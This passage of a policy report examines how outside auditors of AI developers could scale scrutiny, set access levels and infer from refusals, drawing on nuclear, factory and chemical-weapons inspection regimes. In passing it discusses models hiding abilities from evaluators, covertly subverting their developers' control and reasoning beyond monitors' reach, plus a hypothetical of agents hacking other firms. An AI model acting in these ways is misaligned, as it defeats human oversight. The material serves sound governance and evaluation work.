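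Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, because auditors can describe one part correctly and still mislead people about the rest. Two of the four forms of this "abstraction error" they distinguish are "portfolio blindness" and "configuration drift". In portfolio blindness, auditors examine the company's best-known system and overlook a riskier one. The internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face fits this description, since none of the earlier outside reviews had covered it. In configuration drift, the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A company might loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or change which model answers some users, and last month's audit would no longer describe the product.

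"Non-compositional safety" means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but still help cause harm when software links many of its actions into one long task. Conversely, strong controls can make a system fairly safe even if its model is worrying, so testing parts separately can mislead in either direction. "Boundary mismatch" is a security problem in which a company guards its public service well but its internal storage badly, so a thief can copy the model and run it without the safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

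Nobody has measured how often narrow audits mislead people, but the Hugging Face case shows that they can. A wide scope, however, leaves less time for each system. Auditors with 100 working days and 20 systems can give each system only five days, which may be too few to find anything. A reasonable compromise is for the company to supply a complete list of its systems and hardware every year, and for the auditors to examine only some of them in depth. The auditors should choose which ones, partly at random.

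### Matching frequency to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| Pace of change | Examples | When auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, release procedures, security | Once or twice a year |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, incidents | When each event happens |
| Constant | Settings, model behaviour, how people use the system | Continuously, with automatic monitoring |

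Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. After a material change, the certification would automatically drop to a lower level or await review. Similarly, aviation regulators require a firm to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but nobody has agreed how much an AI model's abilities must change before auditors should look again. Companies are also supposed to tell auditors about coming changes, but one with something to hide might not. Automatic monitoring would help auditors notice unreported changes.

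This scheme sets audit frequency mainly by the pace of change. Nuclear inspectors, factory inspectors and the American reactor regulator have also reduced inspections because earlier results were good.

### How the IAEA relaxes nuclear inspections

The IAEA relaxes inspections only in countries that have received its broader conclusion, which covers undeclared as well as declared nuclear material. The agency re-evaluates this conclusion every year (IAEA, 2014). Countries with the conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, a combination of older and newer inspection measures adapted to each country. In 2024, 71 of the 75 countries with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards, according to JAEA.

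Much of the saving comes from checking spent reactor fuel less often. Nobody can use the plutonium in spent fuel for a bomb without first separating it in a reprocessing plant. The IAEA usually aims to detect missing spent fuel within three months, in case the country has a secret plant ready to start. Once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared facilities, it can extend this goal to a year, because anyone who took the fuel would still need somewhere to process it. So the IAEA checks one step towards a bomb less often because it is confident that another step is missing, not just because the country has a good record.

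The safeguards specialists Xerri and Nackaerts put the savings in 2004 at about 5 per cent of all inspection days, and about 20 per cent at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. These savings come late, because a country usually goes through several years of heavier inspection before it first receives the broader conclusion.

The IAEA also makes some of its visits hard to predict. In 2014 it had short-notice inspection schemes at 46 facilities and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50. Some operators send "mailbox declarations", which are time-stamped records of their work that they can't withdraw, and inspectors later check a random selection. The operator commits to its account before it knows which entries inspectors will check, as in the imaginary inspection of a training run.

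The 2014 document also describes plans to tailor inspections in every country, including those without the broader conclusion. Analysts would first list the technically plausible ways a country could obtain weapons material. For example, a country might take uranium from a declared plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in a declared research reactor and secretly extract the plutonium. Inspectors would then set an objective for each step and prioritize some steps. The IAEA acknowledged that inspectors under the older rules had concentrated more on completing a list of activities than on achieving their purpose.

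Russia and several other countries objected to this "state-level concept". They feared the agency would treat countries differently for political reasons and rely on intelligence from their rivals. The IAEA answered that its analysts would consider what a country was technically able to do, without judging its intentions. It also said it would use only measures already in each country's agreements and would not shift inspections from one group of countries to another. A later IAEA report describes continuing work to make the plans consistent and non-discriminatory.

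AI companies could make the same complaint if auditors inspected one developer more than its rivals. Auditors could answer it better if they had published, before the first audit, the criteria for relaxing or tightening inspections.

### Switching rules in factories

Factory inspectors already work to such published criteria. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for sampling goods in batches, has three levels of inspection and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose a buyer receives batches of 1,000 parts and will accept an average of at most 1 per cent defective. The table shows the standard's sampling plans for this case, with the chance that each would reject a batch from a production line where 5 per cent of parts are defective.

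| Level | Parts tested | Defective parts allowed | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 91% |
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 77% |
| Reduced | 32 | 1 | 48% |

Inspection starts at the normal level. If two of any five consecutive batches fail, inspectors move to the tightened level, and they return to normal after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail at the tightened level, the buyer stops accepting goods until the supplier has dealt with the cause.

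A supplier earns reduced inspection through a points score. In this example, each batch with no more than one defective part in the sample earns three points, and any other batch resets the score to zero. The supplier needs 30 points, or ten good batches in a row. Production must also be steady, and the authority responsible for the inspections must agree to the change. A single failed batch or irregular production ends reduced inspection.

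Under these rules, lighter inspection takes a long time to earn but can be lost quickly, and anyone can calculate how much it weakens the check. Here it lowers the chance of rejecting a bad batch from 77 to 48 per cent. But the rules suit a long series of similar items, and a company with one audit a year would need ten years to collect 30 points. They would work better for records that an AI company produces all the time, such as test logs and release checklists, with each month's records treated as a batch.

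### Cuts in US reactor inspections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recently made large cuts to its inspections, citing a good safety record. Its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since April 2000, consists of baseline inspections at every plant and extra ones at plants that perform badly. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted to reduce the baseline. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction at 38 per cent of inspection hours, including changes made in 2025 and security changes that were still proposals. A typical two-reactor site had about 2,012 hours a year, so roughly 1,250 would remain.

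The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is cutting security inspections at nuclear plants by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC now leads the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, but by 2028 plant operators will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

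The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) cites evidence that the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Reactor scrams, or rapid shutdowns, have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The more serious inspection findings have been about 70 per cent less frequent since 2015 than before, partly because the thresholds for security findings changed.

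The shutdown figures are the most convincing, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is there. The number of minor findings depends much more on the inspectors. It fell after the NRC told them to apply the threshold for recording a finding more consistently, and again when the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020. The staff therefore gave the minor findings less weight.

The staff also paid particular attention to inspection procedures that rarely found anything, though they acknowledged that inspections have value even without findings. Counts of findings can't show whether a problem is naturally rare, deterred by the inspections or missed, and inspecting less is safe only if the problem is naturally rare. The staff tried to allow for this by considering the risk of not inspecting each area and by surveying inspectors.

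One of the procedures the NRC staff proposed to eliminate checks the performance indicators that plants report about themselves. It had produced very few findings, and its important parts would move into other procedures. But the staff had used improvements in those indicators to justify the overall cut, so checking them is a poor place to save effort. The NRC is also changing the threshold for recording minor findings and expects to document fewer of them. A lower count after 2026 will therefore not be evidence that plants are safer.

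The review responded to government directives as well as to the evidence. A 2024 law required the NRC to make oversight more efficient, and a May 2025 presidential order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours the improved record justified.

The new baseline still covers every subject that the old one did, and at least two inspectors will stay at each plant. Fire protection loses only a few checks a year, because internal fires contribute significantly to the risk of core damage. The cuts to engineering inspections are larger. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided to hold a revised 175-hour inspection every three years instead of annually. They ordered a review after 24 months and allowed the staff to restore inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance",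 but did not define such a decline, whereas ISO 2859-1 specifies exactly which results end reduced inspection in a factory.

### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

When regulators can do fewer inspections, it matters more which sites they choose. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

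When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Random visits were less likely than the regulator's chosen ones to reach extreme polluters, which bear most of the costs of enforcement. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the ordinary group. In terms of the inspection game, the experiment doubled the probability of an inspection mostly where the expected penalty was low.

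Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses which plants to inspect as when the same number of inspections are assigned at random. This estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to their experiment, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

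An AI auditor should direct most of its effort where it expects trouble, such as internal agents with wide permissions. But it should also check some systems at random, because random checks reach systems it wrongly believes are safe and help correct that belief. If targeted checks were three times as effective as random ones, an auditor that chose a fifth of its checks at random would lose only about 13 per cent of the immediate effect of targeting them all.

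### A rule for an AI developer

An auditor could combine these methods in one rule, published before the first audit. The numbers below are illustrative.

A clean audit would count towards relief only if the company had given full access and a complete list of its systems, and if the auditors had measured their detection probability, for example with planted failures. How many clean audits a company needs, k, then depends on that probability. Suppose that readers start with a 10 per cent probability of a hidden failure and want it below 2 per cent. For the three detection targets in the IAEA's older inspection rules, the calculation from earlier in the report gives these values of k:

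| Detection probability | Clean audits needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 20% | 8 |

An auditor who uses planted failures should require at least two clean audits even after finding 90 per cent of them, because real failures may be harder to find. If the detection probability is 50 per cent, three clean audits would allow the following changes.

| Part of the audit | Full scope | After three clean audits |
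|---|---|---|
| List of systems and compute accounting | Complete, every year | No change |
| Automatic monitoring and incident records | Continuous | No change |
| New models | Full review | Shorter review if auditors have already examined that class of model |
| Test logs and release records | Random sample of 59 from each set | Random sample of 29 from each set |
| Governance and security interviews | All main departments every year | Half of them each year, chosen at random |
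| Unannounced checks | 1 in 4 chance each month | 1 in 6 chance each month |

If 5 per cent of a large set of records were bad and the auditors recognised every bad record they sampled, the smaller sample would reduce the chance of finding at least one from 95 to 77 per cent. The auditors should publish this reduction along with the decision to use a smaller sample.

The unannounced checks are the random minimum and must stay frequent enough to deter violations. At a 1 in 6 chance each month, the company would receive two a year on average, with an 11 per cent chance of none in a given year. Each check would include at least one system drawn at random from the complete list, so no internal model could become exempt because earlier ones had been safe. In Illinois, relief could make the yearly audit shallower but could not cancel it.

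Four kinds of event would restore full scope:

- The company develops a new class of model. Auditors could define this as one that crosses a danger threshold in the company's own framework, uses five times as much training compute as any model they have examined, or can act without supervision in new places. The full review of models and safeguards would take place before the company uses the model internally, not only before it sells it.
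- The company adopts a new training method. Auditors would repeat all tests of behaviour and monitoring, because a method that changes how a model writes out its reasoning, for example, could make an old monitoring system useless.
- There is a serious incident. Auditors would return to full scope in every part of the company connected with it, or in the whole company if its own monitoring had missed the incident or managers had reported it late.
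- The company refuses access. The whole company would return to full scope and its count of clean audits would go back to zero. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference from a refusal without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow, with a fair process for settling disputes.

Inspectors can also lose access without anyone refusing it. Ukraine was under integrated safeguards in 2014, but the war has since prevented the IAEA from renewing the broader conclusion. An AI auditor who lost access because of a fire or a broken recording system should likewise withhold a clean result without accusing the company.

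Suppose a developer passes its audits in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and receives relief in 2031. That spring it trains a new class of model, so the auditors return to full scope for models and safeguards but continue to interview only half the departments. In November an outsider discovers that the developer's agents have been breaking into other companies' systems. Audits then return to full scope for the whole company, and if those from 2032 to 2034 are clean, the developer can receive relief again in 2035.

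### Does AI change too fast for a past record to count?

AI developers may change too quickly for three yearly audits to mean much. METR's two sabotage reviews of Anthropic were only five months apart but concerned different models. If every new model restarted the count of clean audits, no company would ever earn lighter audits, but if the count never restarted, companies would get credit for models they no longer use.

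How serious this is depends on how often new failures begin. Suppose each audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding an existing failure, and a failure continues until somebody finds it. The table shows the probability of a hidden failure just before the next audit, after a very long run of clean results.

| Chance that a failure begins in a year | Audit every year | Audit every three years |
|---|---|---|
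| 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 54% |

In the bottom row, a company with a perfect record still has a one in five chance of a hidden failure under yearly audits, and auditing less often makes that chance much higher. The objection is therefore correct for parts of a company that change this fast, and past results should not reduce how often they are checked. In the top row, a company that moved from yearly audits to one every three years would still have only a 6 per cent chance of a hidden failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure could do.

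Nobody has measured these rates at AI developers, though governance and record-keeping probably change more slowly than models do. A company that doubles its staff or replaces its safety leadership should lose its relief in those areas too. Controls can also fail while everyone assumes they are working, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier showed. Testing the classifier every day on known bad examples might have exposed the gap quickly, which is why the rule never relaxes automatic monitoring.

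The NRC also treats new technology separately, applying its cuts only to the existing fleet of large light-water reactors while its staff develop another oversight programme for advanced designs. Those cuts followed 25 years of records from dozens of similar plants, whereas AI auditors will have records from a handful of companies, and Illinois requires no audits before 2028. With k at three, the first developers could qualify for cuts in 2031, and only for smaller record samples, fewer interviews, less frequent unannounced checks and shorter reviews of familiar models.

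## What should auditors see, and what may be withheld?

A clean record should count in a company's favour only if the auditors had full access, but no developer lets outsiders see everything. Some files would help a thief copy a model, others belong to customers, and many have nothing to do with safety. Somebody has to decide what the auditors can do without, and that decision affects how much a clean result should count. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem with factories and military bases. They agreed on managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected party shield secrets while still allowing inspectors to answer their question.

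### Managed access in chemical inspections

The convention's Verification Annex describes managed access most fully for challenge inspections, which a member demands because it suspects a violation. Once the inspectors are at the site, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors tell the host which buildings, rooms and records they want to see. They must be as unintrusive as their task allows.
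2. The host protects what it considers secret. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
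3. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
4. The inspectors report the facts they found and assess how much access and cooperation the host gave them.
5. The Executive Council reviews the report and decides whether the host broke the convention.

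The host therefore decides what to cover, but not whether the alternative it offers is good enough. It may also cite constitutional limits on searches, though not to conceal a violation.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a tank at a pesticide factory contains a listed chemical, but the owner regards the recipe as a trade secret. The owner could cover the control panel and let the inspectors sample the tank with an instrument that shows only whether a listed chemical is present. The inspectors would get their answer without learning the recipe, because their question is narrow. If they wanted to know whether the factory was well run, they would need to see the control panel.

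Inspectors have used these rules only in exercises. New START provides better evidence that covering sensitive items can work, because its inspectors could count warheads that the host had covered.

### Reading rooms, clean rooms and secure enclaves

AI companies can protect secrets by controlling how auditors see them. In a reading room, auditors study documents on site and take away only their notes. In a clean room, they work on computers that the company controls, and nothing leaves without the company's approval.

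METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks in conditions close to a clean room. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They still found new vulnerabilities, so an audit can be useful under strict security. The publication terms did more to keep information from the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

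A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that processes data without revealing it. Auditors could run an agreed test on a model inside one and receive only the result. The company would not need to see the test questions either, so it could not train the model to answer them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider such tools promising but not yet ready for reliable use at scale. The tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once.

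Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. Such summaries may be unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

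| Method in chemical inspections | Counterpart at an AI company | Main weakness at the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers, covering equipment | Redacting documents before auditors read them | Auditors can't tell whether the hidden text mattered |
| Admitting one inspector | Letting one auditor read the original on site | The rest of the team must rely on that person |
| Testing only for listed chemicals | Running an agreed test in a secure enclave | The test may ask the wrong question |
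| Letting inspectors choose some of the buildings | Letting auditors choose some of the logs or saved versions of a model | The company may have left items off the list |

Who chooses which records to withhold can matter more than how many are withheld. Suppose one of a company's records shows a violation, and an audit of all the records would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. Withholding a random tenth of the records would lower that chance only to 45 per cent. But if the company chooses which tenth to withhold, it can include the incriminating record and reduce the chance to zero.

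### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level sets how testers can access the model and how much information they get about it. They do not say what a clean result would mean at each level, so the last column is an inference from the methods available.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | What a clean result supports |
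|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Sending questions and reading answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | These questions brought out no dangerous ability |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data as well | Substantial, such as training methods and safeguards | Models with much greater capabilities | Better-informed attempts to bring out a dangerous ability also failed |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the internals, including further training | Comprehensive, such as training data and internal test results | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | Examining and retraining the model also revealed no dangerous ability |

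At AL1, an evaluator who gets a poor answer may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it. Reading the model's chain of thought can help, if the company allows it. At AL2, the evaluator might also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. These make some measurements more precise and can reveal that the model nearly gave a dangerous answer. At AL3, the evaluator can train the model further on chosen examples, which may bring out an ability that doesn't appear in ordinary tests.

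How much auditors can learn also depends on how long they have access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. New tests take time to design and debug, so an evaluator with white-box access for three days might learn less than one with grey-box access for a month.

The levels are also meant to clarify European rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

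People don't yet use the labels consistently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the three levels but put further training on an evaluator's own data in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access. An audit report should therefore state the access level and list what the auditors were able to do.

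Even AL3 covers only the model. Auditors also need computing records, incident logs and interviews to check whether the company has trained another model, ignored an employee's warning or switched off a monitor.

### The security risks of access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff. They identify seven security risks in giving evaluators access. A person with access could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn how to bypass its safeguards. Access can also cause harm the evaluator never intended, if someone exposes a file by accident, a hacker steals an evaluator's password, or an account remains open after the work ends.

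These risks grow with access, but they also depend on the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues separate reading a model's internals from changing them. An auditor looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity doesn't need to change the model the company is using, and one who wants to retrain it can work on a copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires, ending that access on a set date and planning for a breach. They also assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

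The severity ratings in the report are expert judgements, not measured rates of leaks or theft. Google, which supported the project, is a developer and has an interest in how much access becomes standard for auditors. But evaluators also took part, and the report argues for making deeper access safe enough to grant.

Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could pass on what they have learned at one company without copying any files. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between audit firms and AI companies. These would not stop the same person from auditing two competing companies, so audit firms might also need separate teams for competing clients.

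Incidents at two external testers, which OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, showed that testing can also endanger outsiders. An evaluator who receives a less restricted model therefore needs better containment, which a secure reading room does not provide.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced the deepest access any AI company had publicly agreed to give an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets.

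Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was withheld.

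Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing bank examiners permanently in the largest banks. Like the examiners, METR's researchers are physically present, but they have no legal powers and depend on Anthropic's agreement.

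Excluding the architecture could matter to safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, monitors that depend on its written reasoning would become less useful. Under the chemical convention's approach, Anthropic could keep the design secret but would have to help METR establish that the monitors still worked, perhaps by letting METR test them on that model.

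Other evaluators get less access than METR, the only one in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. That report disclosed the eleven-month gap in a filter, an important recent failure in the area SecureBio is reviewing, but SecureBio cannot publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

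### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The main terms come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Apollo's own announcement.

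| Assessor | Subject | Access | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
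| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally; a follow-on of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

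Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, which it defines as a model trying to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The questions are whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether related reasoning would be detectable.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This last condition is valuable but hard to enforce, because a document can be both a trade secret and embarrassing, and Apollo may never see the document to judge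 why OpenAI withheld it.

Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact the supporting evidence. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is better than letting the company edit the conclusions, though readers have to trust Apollo about evidence they can't see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, so that someone besides the auditor could check the conclusions against the evidence.

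The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but if that week's logs fall outside the agreed scope, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

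Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore can't report a problem quietly through the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI staff discuss their work.

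EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In response to earlier criticism, OpenAI said that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI has not yet given these assessors employee-like access. The gap is clearest in METR's project, where METR can set its own priorities but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI presents the four agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, but thezvi observes that none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's planned second assessment would come closest,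 since it concerns a safeguard the company operates.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

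Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and he called the stated grounds for the dismissals a pretext. Korbak believed the real reason was his repeated warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang wrote that the dismissals showed remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

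OpenAI denies this. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called their conduct a significant breach of trust, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed the violations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that nobody was fired for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

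The public statements aren't enough to determine who is right. The researchers describe what OpenAI told them but can't show its internal reasons, and OpenAI has described a breach without publishing evidence of it. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that OpenAI enforced it more harshly because they were outspoken.

If OpenAI's staff don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, and interviews will be less likely to expose a problem. A company can reduce this effect by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and protecting anyone who follows those rules. It could also let a neutral party review any dismissal connected with an audit. Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help too.

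### Do clean results justify less access, or more?

A developer with a clean record may argue that auditors should now see less because they have looked repeatedly and found nothing. An auditor may answer that it needs to see more because the company never let anyone look properly, so the earlier results mean nothing. Either argument, on its own, could justify the same demand indefinitely.

One audit with deeper access can provide more evidence than several black-box audits. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent probability of a hidden violation, and each black-box audit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation if there is one. If the audits are independent, five clean results lower the probability of a violation to about 6.2 per cent. A single clean audit with deeper access and a 50 per cent chance of detection would lower it from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

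After those five results, another black-box audit would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding a violation, compared with 3.1 per cent for the deeper one. A clean record from shallow audits is therefore a reason to switch to deeper audits rather than to reduce auditing. If the earlier audits were deep, the developer has a better case for reducing scrutiny, though mainly by having auditors use their access less often. The auditors should keep their right of access, because a company that knows which records are permanently off limits also knows where to hide a problem.

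Each extra file an auditor sees brings some risk of a leak, so an auditor who wants more access should have to say what it would add. For example, an auditor might need the training data to check whether the company trained the model on the auditor's test questions. A company or a court can assess a specific reason like this, but not a general claim that more access is always better.

Experience with arms control suggests that uneventful inspections can make deeper ones acceptable. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators usually assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, because both sides would have been reluctant to accept a direct count. New START allowed direct counts. Anderson and McDonald attribute this change to decades of inspections, which had taught both militaries how to host inspectors without revealing other secrets.

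This evidence has limits, because familiarity makes deeper access possible but doesn't make governments want it. Inspections under New START were deeper in one respect than those under the original START treaty, but narrower in others because there were fewer types of inspection. The United States and Russia also agreed in principle in 1997 to count warheads in storage, but never did so.

The same thing may be happening at OpenAI. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval before publication and made their own terms confidential. A year later, Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The Hugging Face attack and the political pressure that followed it helped bring about this change, and experience may have too.

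An audit with no known leaks is also evidence that the auditor can keep secrets. If METR spends a year inside Anthropic and Anthropic finds no leaks, it has more reason to trust METR with the model's architecture, though it may have failed to notice a leak.

### When a company refuses

Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference after an unjustified refusal. An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to provide evidence it should have been able to provide. For example, courts sometimes infer that a destroyed document would have hurt the side that destroyed it.

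A company's refusal of an auditor's request is stronger evidence of a violation when innocent companies rarely refuse such requests. Suppose the probability of a violation is 10 per cent, and 60 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of innocent companies would refuse a certain request. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation to 25 per cent. If both groups were equally likely to refuse, the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

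Managed access makes refusals more informative because innocent companies can agree to it at less risk. Suppose auditors offer to send one person to read the document on site, and only 2 per cent of innocent companies would still refuse, compared with 30 per cent of violators. If the probability of a violation was 10 per cent beforehand, a refusal raises it to about 63 per cent. Auditors should therefore offer a protected alternative before inferring anything from a refusal, and the company should be able to propose a different one if it would let the auditors answer the same question.

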